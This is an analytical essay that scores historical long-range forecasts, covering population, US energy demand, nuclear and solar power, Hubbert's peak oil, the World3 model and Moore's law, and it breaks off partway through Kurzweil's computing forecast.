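The UN's stated probabilities have changed much more than its central projections. In 2019 it gave a 27 per cent chance that the world's population would stop growing before 2100. In 2024 it gave an 80 per cent chance of a peak this century. Yet the 2024 projection of 10.2 billion for 2100 is well inside the 2019 range of 9.4 to 12.7 billion. The 2019 projection was almost flat by the end of the century, so a small reduction in fertility was enough to move the peak to before 2100.

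A more serious problem is that demographers' best guide, the theory of the demographic transition, does not predict where fertility will settle after it falls. In this transition, which Notestein and others described, death rates fall first and birth rates follow. The theory helped forecasters anticipate the slowdown in world growth, because once fertility began to fall in a country, they could expect it to keep falling. For a long time the UN assumed that fertility would then converge on 2.1 children per woman, the number that keeps a population stable, and some demographers criticised this. The UN's current model allows fertility to settle well below that level and to differ between countries.

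About half of the world's people live in countries where fertility is at or below 2.1. Forecasters are also looking further ahead. *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), from the Austrian institute IIASA, describes new projections by its researcher Samir KC for 200 countries and territories up to 2300. The longest UN world forecast that can yet be checked against the actual population covers less than seventy years.

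## Energy demand, nuclear power and solar power

Unlike demographers, who could count many of the people in their forecasts in advance, energy forecasters had to make predictions about machines that mostly did not exist yet. Nobody knew how much energy Americans' cars, refrigerators and air conditioners would need in 2000.

The United States used about 103 exajoules of energy in 2000 (an exajoule is a billion billion joules), far less than most forecasters had expected. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) charts this figure against dozens of forecasts that the US Department of Energy collected in 1979, and it lies at the very bottom of their range. The table gives four of the forecasts the paper discusses.

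| Forecast | Energy use in 2000 (exajoules) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, 1963 | 141 | +37% |
| Dupree and West, 1972 | 201 | +95% |
| Dupree's revision, 1975 | 172 | +67% |
| Hudson and Jorgenson, 1979 | 168 | +63% |

### How a growth rate compounds

Dupree and West, writing for the US Department of the Interior, made the last official forecast before the oil embargo of 1973, when Arab producers stopped selling to the United States. They assumed that energy use would keep growing by 3.6 per cent a year, about the rate of the previous two decades. Over 28 years that multiplies the starting amount by

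1.036²⁸ = 2.69

which turns about 75 exajoules in 1972 into 201. Energy use actually grew by about 1.15 per cent a year, and 1.0115²⁸ is only 1.38.

The forecast growth rate was therefore about two and a half percentage points too high. An error of that size makes a forecast 13 per cent too high after five years, but 95 per cent too high after 28. Even a rate one percentage point lower, 2.6 per cent, would have given 153 exajoules.

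A forecast of no change, at 75 exajoules, would have missed by 28, while Dupree and West missed by 98, so their skill score relative to it is 1 − 98/28, or −2.5. Adding the same number of exajoules each year as in the previous two decades, instead of the same percentage, gives about 128. The choice between a straight line and a constant percentage makes little difference over five years, but in this forecast it accounts for about three quarters of the error.

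### What the models left out

The embargo pushed up prices, and Americans responded by using energy more efficiently. Dupree's 1975 revision allowed for higher prices and new government policies but was still two thirds too high.

Errors in forecasts of energy demand did not come mainly from wrong price assumptions. In 1979, the economists Hudson and Jorgenson forecast demand with an econometric model, which used past data to estimate how energy use responds to prices and other influences. They assumed that in 2000 oil would cost roughly $25 a barrel and electricity about 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, in 2000 dollars. Both figures were close to the actual prices, yet their forecast of demand was 63 per cent too high.

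Craig and colleagues cite an analysis by Sanstad, Koomey and Laitner of the models behind similar forecasts from 1980. The models give the right energy consumption for 2000 only when run with energy prices several times higher than the real ones. Sanstad's group attributes this to a structural error, which was that the models did not let economic conditions lead to technical progress. Correct prices would therefore have improved Hudson and Jorgenson's forecast very little, whereas correct inputs greatly improve Hansen's 1988 climate projection.

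More elaborate methods did not reliably improve forecasts. W. R. Huss compared American electric utilities' forecasts for 1972–1982 and found econometric techniques no more accurate than extending the trend or using judgement. At IIASA, visiting scholar Will Keepin reproduced the results of a multimillion-dollar energy study almost exactly with a hand calculator and some of the study's input assumptions, which showed that the computer model had added almost nothing to what its builders assumed at the start.

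### Right in 1980, wrong in 2000

The oldest forecast in the table was the most accurate. Hans Landsberg and colleagues at Resources for the Future, an American research organisation, published it in 1963 and assumed steady growth. Energy use grew faster than they expected during the 1960s and much more slowly after the embargo, so the two errors roughly cancelled out in 1980. By 2000 the forecast was 37 per cent too high.

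Dupree and West had nine more years of data but did much worse, probably because those years included unusually fast growth. Landsberg, looking back in 1985, wrote that a forecaster is "a captive of the time of writing or calculating".

Official forecasts improved greatly in the 1980s, at least for total consumption. In *The Accuracy of Past Projections of U.S. Energy Consumption*, O'Neill and Desai (2003) examined the annual projections that the US Energy Information Administration had published since 1982. The average error was about 2 per cent for projections less than 10 years ahead and about 4 per cent for those 10 to 13 years ahead. By comparison, a 1990 forecast of no change in consumption would have been about 16 per cent too low by 2000.

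These small errors concealed larger ones. Energy consumption equals the size of the economy multiplied by energy intensity, the energy used per dollar of output. At ten years or more, the EIA's projections of economic output were more than 15 per cent too high and its projections of energy intensity more than 15 per cent too low. If output is 17 per cent too high and intensity 18 per cent too low, for example, the result is

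1.17 × 0.82 = 0.96

or only 4 per cent too low. Correcting one of the two errors would have made the consumption forecast much worse. O'Neill and Desai also found no improvement in any of the three projections over two decades, although the EIA adopted a more detailed model in 1994.

Prices were much harder to forecast than quantities. Sanchez's *Annual Energy Outlook Forecast Evaluation*, the EIA's review of its own outlooks from 1982 to 2002, reports average errors of 1.9 per cent for total consumption, 49 per cent for world oil prices and 61 per cent for natural gas prices. The consumption forecasts stayed accurate despite the large price errors partly because people cannot quickly replace their cars and furnaces when fuel prices change.

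A wrong price assumption can even make a demand forecast more accurate. Joskow (2003), in *Energy Policies and Their Consequences After 25 Years*, judges that two American energy studies from 1979, one of them led by Landsberg, have "stood the test of time very well". Landsberg's team assumed that the real price of oil would double by 2000, which it did not. A high assumed price lowers projected demand, and most demand forecasts of the time were too high. Joskow was writing for a collection in honour of the two studies' leaders, so his verdict may be generous.

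### Electricity and nuclear power

Electricity forecasters extrapolated growth in both total energy use and the share of it that went into power stations. In the 1960s the engineer Chauncey Starr observed that this share had been growing by 2.6 per cent a year. At that rate it would have reached 50 per cent in 2000, but the actual share was 33 per cent. If the trend had continued, power stations would be using all the country's energy by about 2027. Starr did not discuss at what level the growth would have to stop.

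Errors in the two trends multiply. Dupree and West forecast 201 exajoules. If half of that had gone to American power stations, they would have used about 100. They actually used about 34, so a planner who combined the two forecasts would have prepared for about three times the energy they needed.

High energy demand suited the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power. In March 1962, in his *Letter to the Chairman, Atomic Energy Commission*, President Kennedy asked the commission to reconsider the role of nuclear power. He also told it to continue its nuclear programmes in the meantime and strengthen them where appropriate. The commission replied in November with *Civilian Nuclear Power* (1962). In the covering letter, it predicted that nuclear power would be competitive by 1968 in places where other fuels were expensive. It also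 admitted that it had not tried to assess what research might do for other sources of energy, so its comparison allowed for improvements only in reactors.

The commission extended the past growth of electricity demand, assumed that reactors would become cheaper and used its own judgement to estimate their growing share of the market. It expected nuclear plants to supply about half of American electricity by 2000, but they supplied about a fifth. The share was close to zero in 1962, so a forecast of no change would have missed by about 20 percentage points. The commission's forecast missed by about 30, so its skill was −0.5.

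Craig and colleagues say the commission meant its forecast to sell nuclear plants, and for a time the forecast helped to sell them. Optimism about costs, along with a law that limited their liability for accidents, led utilities to subsidise early orders. But growth in electricity demand slowed after the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, the cost of plants did not fall as predicted, and by the 1980s new orders had stopped.

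The commission's interest in the result is a good reason to distrust its forecast, but it cannot fully explain why the commission overestimated demand. Hudson and Jorgenson had no such interest, and they overestimated demand too.

The California Energy Commission did better in the 1970s by asking what people used electricity for. Air conditioning had spread through the Sacramento valley since the 1960s, and by the late 1970s nearly every household had it. Demand for cooling could not keep growing as it had, because homes that already had air conditioning would need little more. The commission concluded that electricity growth would slow, and it did. Total electricity use for home air conditioning hardly changed between 1975 and 1999. However, the forecast was partly self-fulfilling, because the same analysis led to state and later federal efficiency standards, which reduced demand further.

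### Lovins's soft path

Amory Lovins, a physicist and environmental campaigner, came closest to the outcome. In a 1976 article in *Foreign Affairs*, he described two futures for American energy. The "hard path" meant more oil and gas wells and more giant coal and nuclear plants. The "soft path" combined much more efficient use of energy with a shift to renewable sources. His graph of the soft path shows almost exactly the right energy use for 2000. Nearly every other forecaster at the time expected far more.

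In "Energy Strategy: The Road Not Taken?", Lovins argued that the United States could and should take the soft path, but he did not predict that it would. He later described the article in Trellis, a website on sustainable business, as offering an "alternative vision of U.S. energy strategy". His figure for 2000 was therefore a projection that depended on the country choosing that path, which it did only partly. RMI, the institute that Lovins co-founded, notes that American energy savings have closely matched the soft-path graph but that the country still relies on fossil fuels.

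The close match in 2000 was also partly due to timing. Lovins's graph shows energy use falling at the end of the century, but actual use rose by 1.7 per cent a year, from 87 exajoules in 1990 to 103 in 2000. The forecast and actual lines happened to meet near 2000, the year later assessments used to score the forecast, much as Landsberg's forecast met the actual figures in 1980.

Lovins still deserves credit for arguing, when most energy experts disagreed, that a growing economy could run on far less energy than the trend implied. He supported this claim with many engineering calculations of what efficient buildings and machines could save. Expert opinion at the time would not have helped anyone recognise the claim's value. Martin Greenberger and colleagues asked nearly 200 energy specialists to grade the main studies of the period from A to E. Those who favoured growth and nuclear power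 gave Lovins an E for analytical quality, while those who favoured conservation gave him an A−.

A similar argument has begun over the electricity that data centres will need for artificial intelligence. RMI's *The Road Not Yet Taken*, published for the article's fiftieth anniversary, objects that forecasts treat this demand as fixed and are already influencing what utilities build. RMI campaigns for efficiency and renewables, so it has an interest in lower forecasts, as the Atomic Energy Commission had in higher ones. Its objection is still reasonable, given how much of the improvement in efficiency the forecasters of the 1970s failed to predict.

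### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which oil-importing countries founded after the 1973 embargo, has made the opposite mistake with solar power, underestimating its growth. Its projections of total energy demand have been fairly good. Paltsev (2016), in *Energy Scenarios*, found that the IEA's 1994 outlook was off by only 10 per cent for world energy demand in 2010. A later analysis of every outlook from 1993 to 2022, summarised in pv magazine, also found the totals largely accurate but the growth of solar power greatly underestimated.

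In 2015 the International Energy Agency's central scenario projected that annual additions of all renewable power would level off at about 144 gigawatts. The Energy Watch Group, a campaigning network, objected that the solar industry had already reached the costs the agency assumed for 2025–2040, according to pv magazine's *IEA renewables forecast "inadequately low" includes "serious errors" says NGO* (2015). In 2018 the central scenario projected that solar additions would fall to 90 gigawatts a year by 2035. Auke Hoekstra, a researcher who charts these projections against the real figures, asked, "Do these guys ever learn?", according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018).

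The world added more than 600 gigawatts of solar power in 2025, including nearly 370 in China, according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA*. Annual additions would have to fall by 85 per cent in ten years for the 2018 scenario to come true.

Extending the trend in annual solar additions would have worked very well. Additions had grown about fifteenfold in the decade to 2018, when they were roughly 100 gigawatts. The same growth rate gives about 670 gigawatts for 2025, but about 10,000 for 2035, which is roughly the capacity of all the world's power stations today. Like Starr's trend in electricity, this growth has to slow at some point, and the IEA's mistake was to keep expecting it to slow too soon.

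The agency replies that the scenarios in its outlook are not forecasts. It presents the central one as the outcome of policies that governments have adopted or plan to adopt. The EIA defends its projections in the same way in *Annual Energy Outlook Forecast Evaluation 2005* (2005), saying that they describe what might happen under current laws and known technology.

This defence is fair for part of the error, since the agency stated its assumption about policy in advance and governments then supported solar power more than they had announced. But it does not excuse the errors in estimating the cost of solar panels, which was the agency's own job. The error also ran in the same direction year after year, which should have prompted the agency to change its method even if each scenario was only conditional. Governments and investors who use the central scenario for planning need to know how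 far it usually falls short.

The agency does call its medium-term report on renewables a forecast. In the 2025 edition, it forecasts about 3,600 gigawatts of new solar power in 2025–2030, or about 600 a year, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). In two scenarios in its long-range outlook, published the same year, additions average 540 to 650 gigawatts a year to 2035, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. In both publications, annual additions therefore grow little or not at all from their 2025 level.

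They may be right this time. Chinese developers hurried to finish projects in 2025 before the government replaced fixed prices with competitive ones, and the United States is ending tax incentives early. If they are underestimating solar again, they are also overestimating how much coal and gas the world will burn, because solar met more than a quarter of the growth in the world's energy demand in 2025.

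## Peak oil and The Limits to Growth

Most forecasters of American energy demand went wrong by assuming that past growth would continue. M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, tried instead to calculate when oil production would have to stop growing. In March 1956 he told a meeting of the American Petroleum Institute that US production would peak between about 1965 and 1970. It peaked in 1970, which made him famous. Production then mostly fell for 38 years but is now well above the old peak.

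### Hubbert's method

Hubbert (1956), in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, starts from two facts about any fuel that forms far more slowly than people burn it. Production begins at zero and must eventually return to zero. And on a graph of yearly production, the area under the curve is the total amount produced, which cannot exceed the amount that people can recover:

∫ P dt ≤ Q

Here P is production per year, t is time and Q is the recoverable resource.

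These facts do not fix the shape of the curve, and Hubbert drew his by hand. He later based it on the logistic equation that Pearl and Reed had fitted to the American population. But the limit on the area under the curve leaves little room to vary its shape once production is large. By the start of 1956 the United States had produced 52.5 billion barrels, about half of it in the previous 16 years, and was producing about 2.4 billion barrels a year.

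Hubbert estimated the total recoverable oil at 150 billion barrels, 130 billion on land and 20 billion offshore. A symmetrical production curve peaks when half the oil has been produced, in this case 75 billion barrels. Reaching that point required another 22.5 billion barrels, or nine years of production at 2.5 billion a year, so the peak would come in about 1965.

In case his estimate was too low, Hubbert also tried 200 billion barrels. The halfway point is then 100 billion, which leaves 47.5 billion to produce before the peak. At an average of 2.8 billion a year, that takes 17 years, until about 1973. Hubbert's hand-drawn curve was not quite symmetrical and peaked earlier, in about 1970. The extra 50 billion barrels, as much oil as in eight fields the size of the giant East Texas field, delayed the peak by only five years.

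### Scoring the forecasts

The 1956 paper contains several forecasts that can now be scored, and the date of the US oil peak is the most successful.

| Forecast | Hubbert's figure | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| US oil peak, if the total is 150 billion barrels | About 1965 | 1970 | 5 years early |
| US oil peak, if the total is 200 billion barrels | About 1970 | 1970 | None |
| US oil production at the 1970 peak (billion barrels a year) | 3.0 | 3.5 | −14% |
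| US natural gas peak | About 1970 | 1973 | 3 years early |
| US gas production at the peak (trillion cubic feet a year) | 14 | 22 | −36% |
| World oil peak | About 2000 | Still growing in 2025 | At least 25 years early |

The exact hit came from the higher total, which Hubbert included as a precaution. His own best estimate gave 1965.

Hubbert was less accurate about the level of oil production. His forecast for 1970 missed by 0.5 billion barrels, while a forecast of no change from 1955 would have missed by 1.1 billion, so his skill was about 0.5. But a straight line through the average production of 1940–1955 and the production of 1955 gives about 3.9 billion barrels for 1970, which is roughly as far off as Hubbert's figure, in the other direction.

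His gas forecast was worse. According to EIA's *Monthly Energy Review* (2026), American companies marketed 9.4 trillion cubic feet of gas in 1955 and 21.9 trillion in 1970. Extending the growth of 1950–1955 in a straight line gives 18.8 trillion for 1970, which is off by 3.1 trillion. Hubbert's forecast was off by 7.9 trillion, so his skill relative to the straight line is 1 − 7.9/3.1, or about −1.5.

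Gas production did fall by about a quarter after 1973, but it reached its low in 1986 and then recovered. By 2025 it was 43 trillion cubic feet, three times the maximum Hubbert thought likely. Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away* (2011) attributes the recovery to prices. Scarcity made gas more expensive, so companies could afford to develop new techniques and extract gas that had not been worth producing. American oil producers had no such help for decades, because the world market set their price. This is probably one reason oil production declined for so much longer.

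Hubbert assumed a world total of 1,250 billion barrels of oil and a peak in annual production at two and a half times the 1955 level, or roughly 14 billion barrels. Annual production had reached 21.7 billion barrels by 1977, according to *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory* (Deming, 2023). Later geologists moved the date of the peak, and one, Kenneth Deffeyes, set it at Thanksgiving Day 2005. In IEEE Spectrum's *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalyptic Thinking*, the energy researcher Vaclav Smil notes that the world produced nearly 14 per cent more crude oil in 2018 than in 2005. World production grew by 3.5 per cent in 2025, according to Rigzone's *Who Is the World's Biggest Oil Producer?*, though this figure includes liquids from natural gas, which Hubbert left out.

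Forecasters now argue mainly about when demand will peak. All three of the International Energy Agency's 2024 scenarios showed oil demand peaking before 2030. A year later the agency brought back a scenario in which demand rises until 2050, as Argus Media's *IEA's WEO brings back no-peak oil scenario* (2025) reports.

### Shale and the fixed resource

American companies reversed the decline in US oil production by combining horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which uses high-pressure fluid to crack rock. This let them produce oil from shale and other rocks that it barely flows through. US production passed its 1970 peak in 2018 and averaged a record 13.7 million barrels a day in 2025, or about 5 billion a year, according to EIA's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026). Hubbert had projected that production would be almost finished by then. Deming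 calculates that production in 2019 was more than 13 times the level on Hubbert's lower curve and more than 6 times the level on his higher one.

Hubbert's curves failed even before the shale boom because companies kept getting more oil out of old fields. Smil puts American production in 2000 at 2.3 times what Hubbert's curve implied. Oil & Gas Journal's *Post-Hubbert challenge is to find new methods to predict production, EUR* argues that growth in the reserves of old fields undermines the method, which assumes that additions to reserves come from new discoveries.

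Hubbert needed to know how much oil people would ever find worth extracting, which depends on prices and technology as well as on the fixed amount in the ground. He knew that companies were recovering only about a third of the oil in their fields. He expected better extraction methods to slow the decline in production after the peak without delaying the peak much.

Hubbert's own paper described how oil production in Illinois had peaked twice. It first peaked around 1910 and declined for 25 years. Then geologists began exploring with seismographs, and in 1940 production reached a second peak about four times as high as the first. Hubbert even expected a third cycle in Illinois, yet he drew a single peak for the whole country. Deming blames his politics, since Hubbert had helped to found a movement that wanted engineers to run the economy, but the Illinois example is enough to show the flaw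 in assuming a single peak, whatever his motives.

Hubbert's accurate date for the US peak also depended on underestimating the recoverable oil. By 2021 the country had produced 239 billion barrels, and at recent rates the total has now passed 250 billion. If the recoverable total is 300 billion, the figure that the US Department of the Interior thought reasonable in 1956, the halfway point is 150 billion and the same calculation puts the peak in the mid-1980s. A better estimate of the resource would therefore have made the date less accurate. Hubbert did say that his estimate covered only oil recoverable by the methods of the 1950s, but he used it to predict total production decades later, when companies would be using other methods.

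### The World3 model

In 1972 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied a similar idea to the whole world economy in *The Limits to Growth*. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues wrote the book for the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with global problems, and it sold millions of copies. Their computer model, World3, runs from 1900 to 2100 and has five sectors: population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution. It tracks stocks, which are quantities that build up or run down over time, such as the number of people, the amount of factory equipment and the minerals left in the ground.

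Two feedback loops drive growth in the model. More people have more children, who start having children 15 to 30 years later. More factories produce more goods, some of which are used to build more factories. Other loops hold growth back, as industry uses up minerals, farmland runs short, and pollution shortens lives and reduces harvests. Because some of these effects take decades to appear, population and industry can grow beyond what the Earth can support and then fall, a pattern the team called "overshoot and collapse".

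The best-known scenario, the standard run, keeps economic and social relationships as they were between 1900 and 1970. Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, explains how resource depletion ends growth in the model. Extracting resources takes 5 per cent of industrial capital until nearly half of them are gone. The share then rises steeply, reaching 60 per cent when a quarter remain, which leaves much less capital for factories and farms.

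The model starts with enough resources to last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. But if use grows by 4 per cent a year, half of the resources are gone after about 45 years, around 2015, and all of them after about 60. Doubling the initial supply adds only about 16 years. As in Hubbert's calculation, a much larger resource delays the end of growth only slightly.

According to Turner (2014), industrial output per person in the standard run starts to fall sharply in about 2015, and population falls after about 2030. In another of the book's 12 scenarios, which assumes twice the resources, pollution causes the collapse instead. In the "stabilized world" scenario, people have smaller families, consume fewer material goods and control pollution, and no collapse occurs.

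Meadows and colleagues called the graphs in *The Limits to Growth* predictions "only in the most limited sense of the word". Turner shows that the book did not predict collapse by 2000, contrary to what many critics have claimed.

### Comparisons with data

Turner's 2008 study compared three scenarios with data for 1970–2000 on population, birth and death rates, food, services, industrial output, resources and pollution. The standard run fitted best, and the scenarios with better technology or deliberate stabilisation fitted poorly. He reached the same conclusion with 40 years of data. *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) compared newer data with four scenarios from a 2005 version of the model, adding measures of human welfare and ecological footprint. This time the scenarios with doubled resources and with better technology fitted best.

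*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) adjusted the model to fit about 50 years of data. A computer changed 35 selected parameters one at a time, keeping the changes that reduced the total error. The table gives the typical error in each series as a share of the average value in the data.

| Series | Standard run | Doubled resources | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
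| Population | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Industrial output | 0.81 | 1.55 | 0.47 |
| Food per person | 1.06 | 0.99 | 1.11 |
| Pollution | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Non-renewable resources | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Services per person | 0.93 | 1.01 | 0.62 |
| Human welfare | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Ecological footprint | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Weighted total | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

Nebel and colleagues call the standard run "alarmingly consistent" with the data, but their table doesn't support this. For industrial output, food, pollution, resources and services, they compared yearly rates of change. The error of 0.81 for industrial output means the model typically missed its growth rate by 81 per cent of the average growth rate. Some of the data are also rough substitutes, such as carbon dioxide for all pollution and fossil fuel use for all non-renewable resources.

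The recalibrated model still collapses, between 2024 and 2030, because resources run short. The best fit came from raising the average lifetime of industrial capital from 2 years to 15 and the delay before pollution takes effect from 20 years to more than a century. With so many adjustable parameters, some improvement in fit was almost certain.

### Agreement before a turning point

All these tests cover mostly years of growth, and a model can describe growth well without being right about how it ends. The standard run and the scenario with doubled resources collapse for different reasons, yet their total errors differ by less than 0.02. Extending past growth with no collapse might have fitted the data as well as either scenario, but these studies compared World3's scenarios with one another and didn't test that alternative.

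A rule of probability shows how little such agreement proves:

odds of collapse after seeing the data = odds before × (probability of the data if collapse is coming ÷ probability of the data if it is not)

Suppose one model predicts steady growth until 2015 followed by collapse, and another predicts steady growth throughout. Both predict the same data for 1970–2010, so the ratio in brackets is 1. Someone who gave collapse a one in ten chance in 1970 should still give it a one in ten chance in 2010, even if the first model has matched the data perfectly for 40 years.

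Turner replies that the scenarios had already diverged enough by 2000 to tell some of them apart. This is true of the stabilized world, but that scenario assumes that people change their behaviour well before any collapse, so its poor fit shows that they did not. The data up to 2000 provide little evidence about whether their actual behaviour leads to collapse.

Defenders also argue that the general pattern matters more than any date or parameter, and that overshoot and collapse still appeared when Nebel and colleagues varied their starting values and weights. But that result shows only that the pattern is built into the equations. Nebel and colleagues themselves say the model's relationships hold only for the "rising edge" of the curves, because a collapse would change how societies work. Craig and colleagues similarly say that nobody can properly validate long-range energy models, because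 the structure of the economy changes.

Data from the growth years can still help test World3's predicted collapse if researchers examine its cause, the rising cost of extracting resources, which should appear before output falls. Both Turner and Nebel's team point to oil, which yields less energy than it once did for each unit of energy used to extract it. This decline is better evidence than a matching population curve, but it concerns only one resource, and American companies have greatly increased oil production from rock that is harder to exploit.

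The first date for a turning point has already passed. In *Is global collapse imminent?* (2015), the Australian economist John Quiggin asked whether anyone would back Turner by forecasting a fall of 5 per cent or more in world industrial output per person in or about 2015. No such fall came that year. Eight years later, Nebel and colleagues found that growth in industrial production had slowed but had not yet reached a turning point. They also reported recent declines in human welfare and a higher death rate in 2020, but the Covid-19 pandemic is a much simpler explanation for those.

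They predict the collapse by 2030 but warn that the timing of the peak is unreliable. If industrial output is still growing in 2031, their recalibrated run will have failed, but they could still say that the collapse is only late.

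## Moore's law and other technology trends

Gordon Moore's 1965 forecast assumed that growth would continue, unlike the work of Hubbert and the World3 team, who tried to calculate when it would stop. Moore was then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian chip maker, and co-founded Intel three years later. His magazine article *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) forecast that the number of components on a chip would double every year, from about 50 in 1965 to 65,000 in 1975.

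Moore forecast the number of components per chip at which each component would be cheapest. Adding components to a chip makes each one cheaper, until the circuit gets so large that defects ruin too many chips. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew his line through five points from 1959 to 1964, the first of which was a single transistor. Ten more doublings, a factor of 1,024, would take 64 components to 65,536.

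Moore checked his forecast in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995). The most complex chip of 1975, a type of memory called a charge-coupled device, had about 32,000 components, roughly half the 65,000 he had predicted. By the ordinary skill score the forecast failed, with a skill of roughly zero, because it missed by 33,000 and a forecast of no change would have missed by about 32,000. But for a quantity that grows by multiplication, it makes more sense to measure errors in doublings. Moore predicted ten doublings and there were about nine, so his skill is 1 − 1/9, or 0.89. Adding ten components a year, as the straight-line trend implied, would have given about 160 components by 1975.

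The growth was less regular than Moore's graphs suggest. Mollick (2006), a historical study of the law, points out that Moore plotted no chips from 1965 to 1968, because the ones on sale were much less advanced than what factories could have made.

### The revision of 1975

*Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) split the growth in components per chip since 1959 into its causes. Chips had become 20 times larger, and finer lines fitted 32 times as many components into the same area, for a combined factor of 640. Annual doubling implied a total factor of about 65,000, which left a factor of roughly 100 for cleverer design, such as using the wasted space between components. The newest memory chips had little wasted space left, so Moore expected at most another factor of four from better design. He predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by 1980.

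The slowdown began immediately, earlier than Moore had forecast. He had expected the old pace to continue for longer because he knew Intel was developing larger charge-coupled memories. Engineers then discovered that radiation from a chip's own packaging could erase stored data. Charge-coupled memories were especially sensitive to this radiation, and the larger ones never went on sale. Moore's forecast would have been more accurate if he had ignored his inside knowledge and relied on his calculation, since a factor of 640 in 16 years is a doubling every 21 months, close to the rate that followed.

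Small differences in doubling time become enormous over several decades.

| Doubling time | Growth in 10 years | Growth in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1,024 times | 1.1 million billion times |
| 18 months | 102 times | 11 billion times |
| 24 months | 32 times | 34 million times |
| 26 months | 25 times | 9 million times |

Journalists often give Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months. In *Gordon E. Moore*, a 1997 Scientific American interview, Moore denied ever saying this, and nobody Mollick asked could trace the figure. Mollick estimates a doubling time of 26 months for memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, but he measured transistors per square millimetre, which leaves out growth in chip size.

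In 1975, Moore forecast only ten years ahead, but his rate of one doubling every two years remained useful for much longer. Starting from 32,000 components in 1975, it gives 34 billion for 2015. The largest processors that year had about 10 billion transistors, so the extrapolation was about three times too high after four decades, an error equal to less than four years of growth at Moore's rate. Assuming annual doubling would have given a figure more than three million times too high.

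### What stopped in the mid-2000s

Transistor counts kept rising, but clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, did not. Moore had noted in 1965 that smaller circuits could run faster on the same power per unit of area. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the rules for this in 1974. The power that a switching transistor uses is roughly

power = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. If engineers shrink every length to 0.7 of its old value, the transistor takes up half the area. Capacitance and voltage can both fall to 0.7, and the clock can run 1.4 times faster. Power then falls to 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4, or about half, so each square millimetre gives off no more heat than before.

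By the mid-2000s, engineers could not lower the voltage much further, because the transistors leaked too much current when switched off. With the voltage fixed, halving a transistor's area leaves its power unchanged and doubles the heat per square millimetre. Manufacturers stopped raising clock speeds and used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip.

Intel's fastest chips went from 100 megahertz in 1994 to 3,800 in 2004, a 38-fold increase. At that rate, they would have reached about 5.5 million megahertz in 2024, but the fastest desktop processors that year ran at about 6,000. In 2004 the trends in clock speed and transistor count looked equally reliable on a graph, and only the physics showed that the growth in clock speed was about to end.

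### Did the industry make the law come true?

Moore said in 1997 that his law had become a self-fulfilling prophecy "in one respect", because companies knew they had to stay on the curve to compete and so put in the effort. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a business history, argues that Moore designed the law as a tool for driving innovation and selling chips. He and his associates also set up industry roadmaps to coordinate the pace, because Intel depended on other companies for materials and equipment.

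Moore, however, said in a *Fortune* interview, *How Intel Took Moore's Law from Idea To Ideology* (Schlender, 2002), that the law did not drive Intel at first and that the company "just tried to move the technology at as fast a rate as made sense". He also told Mollick that he doubted anyone had planned a business around the 1975 forecast. If he was right, planning cannot explain why the first forecast was so accurate.

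Mollick attributes the steadier pace after the late 1970s largely to Japanese competition. Memory chips get much cheaper to make as volume rises, so the first company to sell a new generation could undercut the rest. American firms tried ambitious new techniques for the 64-kilobit generation and ran into delays, while Japanese firms improved their existing designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. A company could therefore lose by trying to move faster than the curve as well as by falling behind it.

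Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* describes a simpler explanation from Walden Rhines, a former chief executive of a chip-design software company. He thinks Moore's law is an example of the learning curve, the tendency of manufacturers in most industries to become more efficient with experience. The costs of many ordinary chemicals have also fallen exponentially, although their makers had no famous law to follow. Planning probably helped chip makers coordinate from the 1980s, but it does not seem necessary for this kind of progress, and it could not keep clock speeds rising.

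### Moravec and Kurzweil

Two writers used trends in computing to forecast when machines would match the processing power of a human brain. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, put the brain at 10 trillion operations a second in *Mind Children* (1988). Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, put it at 20,000 trillion in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Their forecasts of computing power can be scored separately from their claims about the brain and about what machines would do with that power.

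| Forecast | Operations per second | Forecast date | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, $10 million supercomputer | 10 trillion | Before 2010 | 2003 |
| Moravec, $1,000 computer | 10 trillion | 2030 | About 2020 |
| Kurzweil, supercomputer | 20,000 trillion | About 2010 | 2012 |
| Kurzweil, personal computer | 20,000 trillion | About 2020 | Not by 2026 |

Moravec underestimated how quickly computers would improve. In 2003 Virginia Tech built a supercomputer from 1,100 Apple computers for about $5 million, and it reached 10 trillion operations a second. By 2020 a $500 games console could match that speed, but only by using a graphics chip, which suits only tasks that can be split into many parts and run in parallel. An ordinary processor was still much slower.

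Kurzweil's forecast for supercomputers was only about two years early, but his forecast for personal computers failed badly. He started from 2 billion operations a second for $2,000 of specialised chips in 1997 and assumed a doubling every year. After 23 doublings this gives

2 billion × 2²³ ≈ 17,000 trillion

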